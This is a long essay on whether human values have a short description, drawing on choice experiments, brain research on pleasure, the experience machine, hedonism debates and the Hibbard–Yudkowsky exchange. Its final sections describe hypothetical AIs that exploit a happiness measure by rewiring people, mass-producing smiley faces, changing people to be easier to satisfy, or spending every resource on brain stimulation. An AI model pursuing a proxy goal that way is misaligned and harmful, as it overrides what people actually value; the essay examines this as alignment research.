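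Someone who scores every attribute on a single scale avoids all this. Suppose that, for price, comfort and location, flat A scores 9, 4 and 6, B scores 5, 6 and 2, and C scores 4, 5 and 7. The rankings are the same as in the table, but the totals are 19, 13 and 16, and removing one flat doesn't change the order of the other two. Walasek and Brown accept that information richer than ranks would offer a way to avoid the problem. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to people who choose by rank, but we need evidence about real choices to know whether people do choose that way.

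### Preferences that change with the question

There is plenty of evidence that choices are inconsistent, and the attraction effect is a well-studied example. If a shop sells two phones and adds a third that is similar to one of them but clearly worse, more people choose the better of the two similar phones. The usual explanation is that the extra phone changes how much weight people give to battery life and camera quality. Walasek and Brown object that if people really used a common currency, the trade-off between the two would stay the same. They think the extra phone changes which covering value (the standard for comparing the phones) people have in mind, and they expect the effect to disappear if an experimenter tells people that battery life is what matters. But a single-scale theory also predicts this, because people who care only about battery life have nothing to trade off.

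The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied a different kind of reversal. A 90% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £90 are worth the same on average. Many people choose the first bet, yet ask a higher price for the second when selling. As Hayden and Niv explain, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct a preference when asked, rather than looking up a stored value, and that different questions lead them to construct different preferences.

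Walasek and Brown leave bets out of their argument because they think everyday choices are rarely like them. But the bets pose a problem for that argument. Both bets pay only money, so people can apparently reverse their preferences even when the goods are all of one kind.

Defenders of a single scale have two main ways to explain reversals. One is noise. Suppose the chance of choosing A over B is:

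P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If A is worth 5 and B is worth 4.8, the person chooses A about 55% of the time, so they give different answers on two occasions about half the time. But this kind of noise can't explain why adding a worse phone to the options makes a better one more popular.

The other explanation is that people judge a difference by the range of what is available. Say phone A has 20 hours of battery life and a camera rated 5, phone B has 14 hours and a camera rated 8, and the chooser calculates:

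V = battery life / range of battery lives + camera / range of cameras

The ranges are 6 hours for battery life and 3 points for camera rating. Divided by these ranges, A's lead on battery and B's lead on camera are both 1, so the phones tie. Adding a third phone with 8 hours of battery life and a camera rated 8 doubles the battery range to 12 hours, which cuts A's lead to 0.5, so B wins. This chooser puts every option on one scale and still shows the attraction effect. Monkeys choosing between juices seem to correct for changes in range, so this explanation works only if people correct for them less well.

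Uneven attention could have similar effects. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, ran an experiment that fixed in advance what each feature of an option was worth to participants, so there were correct values to compare their choices against. Participants still reacted much more to some features than to others, so an economist who inferred their values from their choices would have got them wrong. Telling participants the value of a feature, even when they already knew it, greatly increased their attention to that feature.

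Hayden and Niv's warning about values that shift with every choice applies just as much to covering values. It would be more informative to study how people trade one thing for another as the amounts change. The psychologist Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept it without hesitation, which Baron takes as a sign that she can weigh the two dangers. Walasek and Brown reply that simple rules can also produce systematic choices. Here, a rule of ignoring tiny risks would also lead her to accept the treatment. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by varying both dangers in small steps. If people accept slightly more risk from the treatment each time the infection gets slightly worse, they are trading one off against the other. If they follow a rule about tiny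 risks, their answers should change suddenly at some point.

Some people say that they can't compare their options. In experiments that Walasek and Brown describe, people chose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, and could also answer "indifferent" or "cannot compare". They answered "cannot compare" almost 20% of the time, mostly where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. So some apparent ties in ordinary surveys are probably failures to compare. Even so, people usually gave another answer, although Walasek and Brown would expect this choice to involve two incommensurable values.

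### Value signals without a common scale

Walasek and Brown agree that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum rises with the value of money, smells, faces and scenery. In addition to Hayden and Niv's objection, they argue that this activity might represent how well an option satisfies whichever covering value is in use. If a committee member were scanned while judging candidates by their teaching on Monday and by their research on Tuesday, as instructed, activity in the same region might track teaching the first day and research the second. It would look like a general value signal even though the committee member had never weighed teaching against research.

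They also point out that a simple rule can produce much the same choices as a scale. Someone who chooses only by the feature on which the options differ most will often choose as if maximising utility. Neuroeconomists answer that the rule fails for goods of different kinds, because it has to compare differences measured in different units. This is a good answer to that rule, but it doesn't address the imaginary committee member.

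One study that Walasek and Brown cite is harder for them to explain. In it, activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money for looking at attractive faces. People who have such a rate have compared the two. Walasek and Brown could say that both serve some covering value, such as enjoyment. But a covering value broad enough to include money and faces starts to look like the universal scale they reject.

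### Sleep or money

Even people who use a single scale might be measuring something other than happiness. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) compared what people would choose with what they thought would make them happier. The study questioned 2,699 Americans: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national sample reached by telephone, and students at Cornell University. One question offered a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or a job paying $140,000 with unusual working hours and 6 hours of sleep. Most people said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier.

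Across all the questions, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements were lopsided:

| Choice | Group | Answers agreed | Most common disagreement | Opposite disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | Patients | 87% | 12% happier with sleep, would choose income | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Students | 75% | 23% happier with sleep, would choose income | 1% |
| Selective or sociable college | Students | 75% | 22% happier at the sociable one, would choose the selective one | 3% |
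| Following a passion or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% happier with the passion, would choose the practical career | 3% |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 3% happier with the apple, would choose the orange | 2% |

The student figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way. If people were simply careless, the disagreements should go in both directions about equally often, as they do for fruit. In all seven questions that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

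The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, the other eleven alone for 21%, and all twelve together for 41%. An extra point of expected happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale. The next most important factors were a sense of purpose (0.12), control over one's life and the happiness of one's family (0.08 each), and social status (0.06). These four factors mattered much less than happiness, but they still mattered after Benjamin and colleagues corrected for measurement error, which they estimated by questioning 230 students twice.

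Asking the same people both questions may encourage them to give different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and expected happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. Disagreements were equally common, at 22%, whether the researchers asked about happiness in life as a whole or in the next few minutes. This counts against a psychological hedonist's possible objection that the practical students were thinking of happiness later in life. A more serious limitation is that the choices were hypothetical, so students might have claimed to be more sensible or ambitious than they are.

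Later surveys used longer lists. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) had about 4,600 Americans choose between combinations of benefits, and found that they gave a lot of weight to family, health, security, values and freedoms as well as to happiness. *What Do People Want?*, by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, used more than half a million choices to estimate how much people value each of 126 aspects of well-being. Its results fit Aristotle's idea of a flourishing life, particularly in the importance of family relationships. All these surveys calculate a weight for each good, which assumes a single scale, so they can't test whether people have one. On that assumption, they find that people value many different goods.

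### Would you plug in?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and that they would be right to, because we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

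Most people refuse the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's story to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

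They may also have been showing *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine they were already in the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man comes to your door, explains that you have been in an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you want to unplug. De Brigard gave each version of the story to about 24 students. Only 3 chose to unplug when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Half did when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 54% did when the story didn't describe their real life.

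If people valued reality above everything else, nearly all the students should have unplugged. About half were willing to, even though it meant giving up the only life they had known. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that status quo bias would now have favoured staying in the machine. The title of De Brigard's (2025) chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, is therefore too strong. The groups were also so small that a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 30% and 70%.

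Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. Another 77 students advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. The machine was recommended by 55%, compared with 16% who would have entered Nozick's machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 12 points of the difference to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing other distractions. Status quo bias therefore seems real, but it explains less than a third of the difference.

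Rowland objects that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality. Someone could value both and think that this much extra pleasure is worth the loss of reality. So Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recommended the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that nobody could answer "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist should say. I think the mistake is less damaging than that suggests, because people without a preference would presumably have split about evenly, and when Rowland asked for reasons, only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters might recommend it in case reality matters too. The experiment is good evidence that people give reality some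 weight, but it can't show how much.

Some of that weight may really be attached to other people. In 2018 Weijers found that 42% of 140 Americans thought they should enter a machine. Of 101 others, who read that all their friends and family had entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. The machine offered improved copies of the same friends, who would presumably have been more enjoyable to be with, so people who stayed for their real friends wanted something the copies couldn't give them. That still counts against hedonism. But participants may have worried about abandoning their friends, although they were told to ignore that, or taken everyone else's decision as a recommendation.

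### Do pleasures feel alike?

People can turn down the experience machine and still be hedonists of a kind, because hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. The philosopher Fred Feldman treats pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something, such as having a friend. One version of hedonism he has proposed counts this pleasure as worth more when the friend is real.

Other philosophers think that pleasures have a feeling in common, but the pleasure of soup doesn't seem to feel anything like the pleasure of a proof. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for a shared feeling and found only that people regard each pleasure as desirable while they are having it. Attitude theorists conclude that an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it for its own sake.

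Those who believe in a shared feeling can reply that it needn't be a separate sensation. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. A trumpet and a waterfall sound very different, but both can be loud, and nobody hears loudness on its own. The rat experiments fit this comparison quite well, since stimulating a hotspot increased 'liking' for sugar but produced no reaction when there was nothing to taste. But they would fit equally well if the hotspot instead strengthened an attitude to the sugar.

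Attitude theorists also have to say which attitude they mean. It can't be 'wanting', because then the rats that kept returning to an electrified rod would have found it pleasant. It must be closer to liking. But if liking an experience just means finding it pleasant, the theory explains pleasantness in terms of itself. The theory also seems to have the explanation backwards, since most people would say they like a hot bath because it is pleasant.

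Some patients who take morphine say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. This report fits two explanations. Attitude theorists will say that the sensation is the same and the patient has stopped minding it. Those who think unpleasant experiences share a common feeling will say that the drug has removed that unpleasantness and left the burning or stabbing.

Ratings have the same limitation. A woman who rates her soup 6 out of 10 and a song 8 may be comparing the strength of one feeling, or how much she likes each. Ratings can show whether pleasantness behaves like a single quantity. Walasek and Brown doubt that it does, because people can't consistently match the loudness of a sound to the brightness of a light, and because answers to questions about well-being separate into at least three components, though these share a statistical core.

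Researchers could try a similar matching test with pleasures. The woman would pick a song exactly as pleasant as her soup, then a massage exactly as pleasant as the song, and then compare the massage with the soup. If the two regularly came out unequal, and tiredness or boredom didn't explain it, it would be hard to maintain that pleasures differ only in amount along one dimension, whether of feeling or of liking. If they came out equal in many settings, pleasantness would look like one quantity, but it would still be an open question whether it was a feeling or an attitude.

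## What the brain evidence implies for the complexity of value

Human value could be complex even if pleasantness is a single quantity, because people may care about many things besides how pleasant their lives are. The best-known argument that they do is based on evolution, with little reference to the brain.

### A thousand shards of desire

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks why people don't care about *inclusive genetic fitness*, the one thing that natural selection favours. This is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an animal passes on, by having offspring or by helping relatives to have them. People invented condoms and still eat chocolate, whereas an animal that cared only about fitness would have sex only to reproduce and would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its chances of reproducing.

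Yudkowsky argues that brains evolved to learn from rewards long before any animal could reason about distant consequences. No early mammal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but one that found fat delicious would eat it anyway. In the same way, selection for reproductive success alone led our ancestors to find many different things rewarding, including helping siblings, forming alliances, winning arguments and discovering things. When they later became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the same rewards. A brain built to pursue reproductive success itself would have needed a complete redesign, along with knowledge about reproductive success that biologists have had for a century at most.

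This explains well why people have many drives, but a hedonist can accept all of it. People might want fat, siblings and arguments only for the pleasure they bring. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review that argues for a large set of innate drives, also describes deep brain structures as translating evolutionary pressures into a "neural currency of pleasure, pain and drive". To find out whether people value their friends or only the pleasure of having them, we have to ask whether they would accept the pleasure without the friends. Most people turn down Nozick's experience machine, which suggests that they want more than the pleasure.

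The evolutionary story also doesn't establish how long a description of the drives would be. "A thousand" is a figure of speech. If it were literal, and each drive took 1,000 characters to describe, the list would be about a megabyte. Nobody could write that by hand and be confident of getting it right, but it is smaller than many phone photos.

### Leaving one value out

A long description would matter less if a nearly complete one worked nearly as well. In *Value is Fragile*, first published in 2009, Yudkowsky argues that it might not, and imagines three minds that each lack one part of human value:

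- A mind without boredom repeats its single best experience for ever.
- A mind that doesn't care whether its feelings correspond to anything real feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends, but has done neither.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would be this bad, only that more than one would be.

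Boredom is useful because it makes people explore, but a capable AI might not have it. It could explore as much as its goal required without wanting variety for its own sake. Someone new to a city should try several restaurants before settling on a favourite. An efficient agent would explore only for as long as exploring was worthwhile and then keep choosing the best option it had found, whereas people get tired of even the best restaurant.

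These examples all leave out a whole value, but a mind that cared slightly too little about novelty might still produce a very good future. How much an error reduces a future's value depends partly on how values combine. Suppose a future has ten features, each scored from 0 to 1. If its overall value is the average of the scores, a future that scores 0 on one feature and 1 on the rest is worth 0.9. If its value is the product, the same future is worth 0, and a future that scores 0.8 on all ten is worth only about 0.11. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers value as a product of factors when arguing that the best futures are fragile.

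Surveys can't easily show which model is right because they usually ask about small changes, for which the two models predict almost the same answers. Even if values multiply, raising two scores from 0.80 to 0.81 improves the total by almost exactly twice as much as raising one. The predictions diverge when a value disappears altogether, and few people have had to choose between futures like that.

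In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson questions the assumption that joy and happiness are very rare. If many kinds of mind can be happy, a future shaped by values unlike ours might still contain a lot that matters. The rat experiments are a reason for caution, because extra dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar without making them 'like' it more. An agent can evidently pursue something without a matching amount of enjoyment, though pursuit and enjoyment usually go together in healthy animals.

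### From one mechanism to one good

People who think that human value is simple could use the brain evidence in an argument like this:

1. One brain system produces every pleasure.
2. So people judge every option by how much pleasure it promises.
3. So pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake.
4. So pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake.
5. Pleasure has a short definition.
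6. So human value has a short description.

The first premise is plausible but far from established. The best evidence for it comes from rats tasting sugar, and drug studies of other pleasures in people have had mixed results.

Even if it is true, people might not judge options by how much pleasure they expect from them. 'Wanting' can lead to a choice without 'liking', and many of the students Benjamin and colleagues questioned said they would pass up the career they expected to make them happier.

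Even if people always chose whatever they expected to enjoy most, their enjoyment might still depend on wanting something else. A mother is delighted when her son comes safely through surgery, but she would probably refuse a pill that made her feel just as delighted whatever happened to him. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century philosopher, pointed out that people often enjoy getting something because they already wanted it. If so, they must want some things other than pleasure.

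Human drives have a common origin in reproductive fitness, but hardly anybody cares about fitness for its own sake. Similarly, if all pleasures had a common cause in the brain, that would be little evidence that people care only about pleasure.

The conclusion that pleasure is the only thing worth having also requires a moral premise. People want cigarettes they would be better off without, so wanting something doesn't make it worth having. A hedonist who relied on what people want would also have to accept the evidence that people want things besides pleasure, such as a sense of purpose.

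The argument therefore fails well before the definition of pleasure matters. Discovering a separate brain circuit for every pleasure would help pluralists just as little, since hedonism is compatible with that.

### Can introspection show that pleasure is good?

Hedonists have a better argument, which doesn't depend on how the brain produces pleasure or makes choices. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from widespread moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as part of a happy ending. People have disagreed just as deeply about slavery, sex and genocide. If there are objective moral facts, at least one side in every such disagreement is wrong. Widespread disagreement then means widespread error, so the processes that produce most of our moral beliefs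 are unreliable, and we should give those beliefs up.

Sinhababu makes one exception, for beliefs that come from *phenomenal introspection*, or attending to what an experience is like. Someone who attends to the experience of seeing a lemon can tell that the experience is bright, and Sinhababu thinks someone who attends to pleasure can tell in the same way that it is good. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares this to how Galileo could trust a telescope about Jupiter's moons because it was reliable about distant things on Earth. Introspection gives us knowledge only of experiences, so we can't use it to find out whether friendship or justice is good. Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing".

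This lets a hedonist use Yudkowsky's account of evolution to argue against pluralism. If people love their children because doing so spread their ancestors' genes, they would believe that family matters for its own sake whether or not it does. But beliefs about your own experience help you survive only if they are mostly right, so Sinhababu expects introspection to have evolved to be reliable.

A pluralist can reply that introspection shows that pleasure *feels* good, which is not obviously the same as showing that it *is* good. Joe Carlsmith develops a version of this reply in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. Some hedonists think the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, and that this value can't be reduced to anything in the natural world. Carlsmith argues that calling our knowledge of this value "direct acquaintance" doesn't explain how we could detect it.

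Sinhababu avoids that problem by holding that goodness is pleasure, as water is H₂O. The argument for this starts from the claim that calling an event good means that every possible moral being should feel pleased about it, for instance by hoping for it. The feeling is right when it is accurate, and Sinhababu argues that pleasure can be accurate about the same thing for everyone only by resembling it. Since only pleasure resembles pleasure, Sinhababu concludes that only pleasure is good. A pluralist will probably reject the claim about resemblance, because hoping that a friend recovers seems right even if a recovery is nothing like hope.

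The claim that pleasure is the only good faces a separate problem. If we stop trusting our other moral beliefs, we have no evidence about whether friendship or knowledge is good in itself. Suppose there are ten such candidates and each has an independent 10% chance of being good in itself. The chance that none of them is good in itself is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so pleasure probably isn't the only good. Sinhababu could start with lower chances on the grounds that simpler theories are more likely to be true, but whether value is simple is the question in dispute.

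The brain evidence also raises some doubt about introspection. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that some patients with electrodes mistook strong 'wanting' for pleasure. If that is right, people can be wrong about whether they are feeling pleasure. Sinhababu's argument allows that introspection can fail in unusual conditions, as eyesight does, so a few strange cases don't refute it. Everyday confusion between wanting and enjoying would be more damaging.

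Even if hedonism is true, value might not be simple. Sinhababu believes that all pleasures share one quality, feeling good, but accepts that if they turn out to feel good in fundamentally different ways, each will have its own kind of goodness. A complete statement of hedonism would then need a list of pleasures and a way to weigh them against each other.

### How innate rewards become learned values

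Newborns like sweet tastes but don't yet care about justice. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents Steven Byrnes's theory of how they come to care about it. Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has largely fixed circuits that provide rewards and reflexes. The nucleus accumbens, which contains a hedonic hotspot, is part of the striatum, so this division doesn't neatly separate 'liking' from learning.

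The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to learned ideas. A researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires may feel ashamed, but evolution can't have built the concept of a scientist into her hypothalamus. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains *Thought Assessors*, circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Babies laugh when they detect slight danger but are basically safe, as when someone tickles them. A circuit that Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before laughter. As the child grows up, this circuit learns to detect the same mixture of danger and safety in an awkward silence or a joke about death, so genes don't need to encode anything about jokes. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors,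 including one that predicts the overall valence of a thought.

On this theory, people with the same innate drives can come to care about different things. A boy who wants approval might grow up ashamed of unpaid debts in one culture and of refusing a duel in another.

A small set of rewards can produce complicated behaviour. The chess program AlphaZero learned superhuman strategies from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. But every strategy is a means of winning, so its goal is simple even though its behaviour is complex. Human values are complex in the relevant way only if people come to want some of the things they learn about for their own sake. A girl who first visits her grandfather for sweets may keep visiting after he stops giving them. She may now value him for his own sake, or his company may provide another innate reward.

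Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, explains how a means could become an end. When a toddler reaches for a bottle and tastes juice, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Many such episodes build a *shard*, a group of tendencies that become active in particular situations, such as when the child sees juice. Once the child can plan, this shard favours plans that lead to juice. It need not favour plans that lead to reward by some other route, because the reward didn't strengthen those plans.

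Byrnes and the shard theorists agree that people learn most of the particular things they care about. They disagree about how much evolution specified in advance. Pope and Turner describe the innate reward circuits as crude and think most of the complexity develops from them, while Byrnes thinks evolution built many specific social instincts. In shard theory, different shards also influence decisions toward different plans, whereas Byrnes thinks the brain gives each thought a single overall valence.

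*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* offers some support for Byrnes. Atlases of the mouse brain have identified thousands of neuron types, with the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats the same types. According to the review, a general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of one circuit, but each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state like loneliness. Stimulation deep in the human brain has caused despair and shame.

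This evidence is only suggestive. Many of the cell types control breathing, swallowing and other functions that have little to do with what people value. The review is also not an independent test, since it credits Byrnes with inspiring the two-part division. Asterisk's article, which is sympathetic to the theory, describes its details as far from validated.

Someone with several innate rewards may still pursue only one of them, depending on how the brain combines them. Suppose a man divides eight free hours between friends (F) and music (M), and his reward is:

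R = ln F + ln M

Each extra hour of either adds less than the one before, so he does best with four hours of each. If the reward were 2F + M, he would spend all eight hours with friends.

### How long a description would have to be

The genome sets a limit on how much of human value can be innate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four types, which takes two bits to record:

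3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

One copy of the human genome holds about 775 megabytes of information, and a person's second copy is nearly identical, so it adds little. Inherited drives must take up far less than 775 megabytes, because the genome also contains the instructions for livers and fingernails, and much of it is repetitive. If all human values were innate, someone who knew how a genome produces a brain could describe them in less than 775 megabytes. But that limit is about 250,000 times the length of a page of code, so it is fully compatible with the complexity thesis.

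Learned values don't have to fit within this limit. Using K for the length of the shortest description, as before, we can say roughly that:

K(an adult's values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + c

Here "experience" includes chance events during development, and the constant c covers the rules by which genes and experience produce an adult. Some rough figures show how much information experience could add:

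| Description | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The word "pleasure" | One word from a dictionary of 100,000 | 17 bits |
| A page of code | 3,000 characters | 3 kilobytes |
| A thousand drives | 1,000 characters each | 1 megabyte |
| Words a person has heard by age 20 | 20,000 a day, at 10 bits each | 180 megabytes |
| The human genome | 2 bits per base pair | 775 megabytes |
| Learned connections in the brain | 1 trillion, at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes |

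The last row is within the range in Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which says the learning subsystem has billions or trillions of adjustable parameters. These parameters could hold hundreds of times as much information as the genome, but most of what people learn is factual, such as where the bakery is, and different experiences may lead to the same values. A description of human values can leave out most details of people's experience if children from very different homes grow up to value much the same things, but it has to include a person's culture if that culture permanently changes what people value for its own sake.

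The word "pleasure" takes only 17 bits to specify to a reader who already knows what it means. A program without a definition of the word would need a rule for calculating how much pleasure a brain contains from its physical state. Picking out one cubic millimetre on an agreed map of the human brain would take about 20 bits, but the rule would also have to specify which cells matter, what they must be doing, and how to allow for differences between people. It would need to cover animals with different brains, and perhaps computers. Nobody knows how to write this rule. It might be very long, or it might be a short general law, not yet discovered, about which physical states are pleasant.

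Small mistakes in the rule could be serious, since the same opioid that increases 'liking' at the front of the rat's accumbens shell reduces it at the back. Even a correct rule could lead to results most people would hate. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an AI that defines pleasure by what hedonic hotspots do, and rewires people to get the greatest possible pleasure from lying on the ground. A committed hedonist might welcome this, but for everyone else it suggests that the definition leaves out something they value, however accurately it describes pleasure.

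Constructionism holds that people learn different emotion concepts in different cultures. Describing all these concepts could take a lot of text, but that doesn't necessarily make human values complex. If a language had 500 emotion words and each took 1,000 characters to explain, the list would take up half a megabyte. For 7,000 languages with no overlap, the total would be 3.5 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the genome. But someone who cared only about valence could ignore the list, because they would consider guilt and grief equally bad whenever they were equally unpleasant.

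The constructionists' universal valence doesn't make value simple, either. A house has a single price, but predicting it may require information about the roof, the local school and the neighbours, and predicting valence may be just as complicated. A hedonist can say these complications only concern what causes pleasure, which an AI could learn without any change to its goal. A pluralist will say that people care about some of those causes for their own sake. Researchers could therefore completely settle the debate over emotions and still not know whether human values have a short description.

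### What language models show

Since 2023, some writers on AI safety have argued that large language models weaken the case for pessimism. Models such as GPT-4 could already answer everyday moral questions much as a sensible person would. These writers conclude that the models' parameters must contain something like a description of human values, and that developers can use it to judge how other AI systems behave.

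This is good evidence that AI can learn a lot about human values from human writing, but the complexity thesis is only about goals that people program directly. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) argues that building a beneficial AI is possible but has no simple solution, and that a wise strategy would involve learning human values in detail. A program can learn to recognise cats in photographs although nobody can write a short rule for doing so, and the same may be true of recognising what people value.

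Language models put an upper limit on the complexity of human values, but for large models the limit is very loose. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, about 1,300 times the size of the genome, and most of them presumably have nothing to do with values. Small models would be more informative. If a 500-megabyte model, with a billion parameters at four bits each, judged unfamiliar moral cases as well as thoughtful people do, then human values and the knowledge needed to apply them would fit into less space than the genome. If researchers could keep shrinking the model without making its judgements worse, the complexity thesis would start to look doubtful.

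The amount of *extra* information needed may already be small. A system that understands people well might need only a short instruction to do what they would approve of after careful thought. The instruction can be short because the system has already learned the rest, just as the single word "pleasure" is enough for someone who knows English. Arbital's statement of the thesis allows this kind of indirect solution.

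Good answers to ordinary questions don't show that a model's judgements would be safe to maximise. Suppose a model judges futures correctly except for one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score. Someone who asks it about a few hundred futures probably won't notice. An AI that searches a million futures for the highest score will find about 100 of these mistakes, and may well choose one of them. A better test of fragility would be to search for the futures a model rates most highly, describe them in detail, and ask people whether they would want to live in them.

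## Proposals to give AI a hedonic or affective goal

An AI that searches for high scores can exploit mistakes in a measure of happiness, as it can in a model of moral judgement. Researchers were arguing about this long before large language models existed, because making people happy seems an obvious goal to give a machine.

### Machines that reward themselves for our happiness

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose main innate emotion would be love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as a permanent source of reward. When an action made people happy, the machine would become more likely to repeat it.

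Hibbard preferred giving machines an affective goal to giving them laws. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argues that the world is too complex for any fixed set of laws, so somebody would have to judge each case. If the machines judged themselves, the laws would be no safeguard. Human judges would be overwhelmed, because the cases would involve machines much more intelligent than they are. His alternative relied on the idea that emotions are part of how brains learn from reward, and it assumed that people's expressions show how happy they are.

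In a 2003 email quoted in Hibbard's *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug would meet this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard later answered that he didn't mean drug-induced ecstasy, and pointed to psychologists' distinction between feeling good and living well, though living well is much harder to recognize from a face.

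In a later chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and wouldn't mistake a smiley face for a happy person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one kind of neural network.

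Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) explains why recognition might still go wrong. Suppose each training photograph has 65,536 pixels (256 by 256), each either black or white. There are then N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that count and those that don't, so there are 2ᴺ possible concepts. Each labelled photograph halves the number of concepts that fit, so a million photographs still leave 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Some of these concepts include molecular smiley faces and some don't. If none of the photographs showed one, the machine has to choose between these concepts on other grounds, which may differ from ours.

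This argument shows that examples alone don't determine which concept a machine learns, but it doesn't show that the machine will learn a bad one. Children learn what a smile is from far fewer than a million examples, even though the same astronomical number of concepts would fit what they have seen. Hibbard may well have been right that an intelligent enough machine could tell a smiley face from a happy person.

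But Yudkowsky also objected that even a powerful machine that knew exactly which faces were smiling could wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start making copies. In 2004 Hibbard suggested that people's expressions of agreement should help define happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling people who say they agree.

By 2008 Hibbard wanted machines to value everyone's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that his original design would have filled the galaxy with smiley faces, but thought this no longer mattered. He and Yudkowsky therefore ended up agreeing about the more serious problem, which is that even for a machine that recognises satisfaction perfectly, changing people can be easier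 than giving them good lives.

### A hundred units to spend

A simple calculation shows how a pleasure maximiser gets to this point. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources. Each unit it spends on ordinary goods, such as meals, concerts and train tickets to see friends, adds 1 unit of measured pleasure. Each unit it spends on stimulating people's brains directly adds 10. If it spends x units on stimulation, then:

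measured pleasure = 10x + (100 − x) = 100 + 9x

The total rises with x, so the AI spends its whole budget on stimulation and scores 1,000 instead of 100. It would do the same if stimulation added only 1.01 units, because even a small advantage makes the total rise with x.

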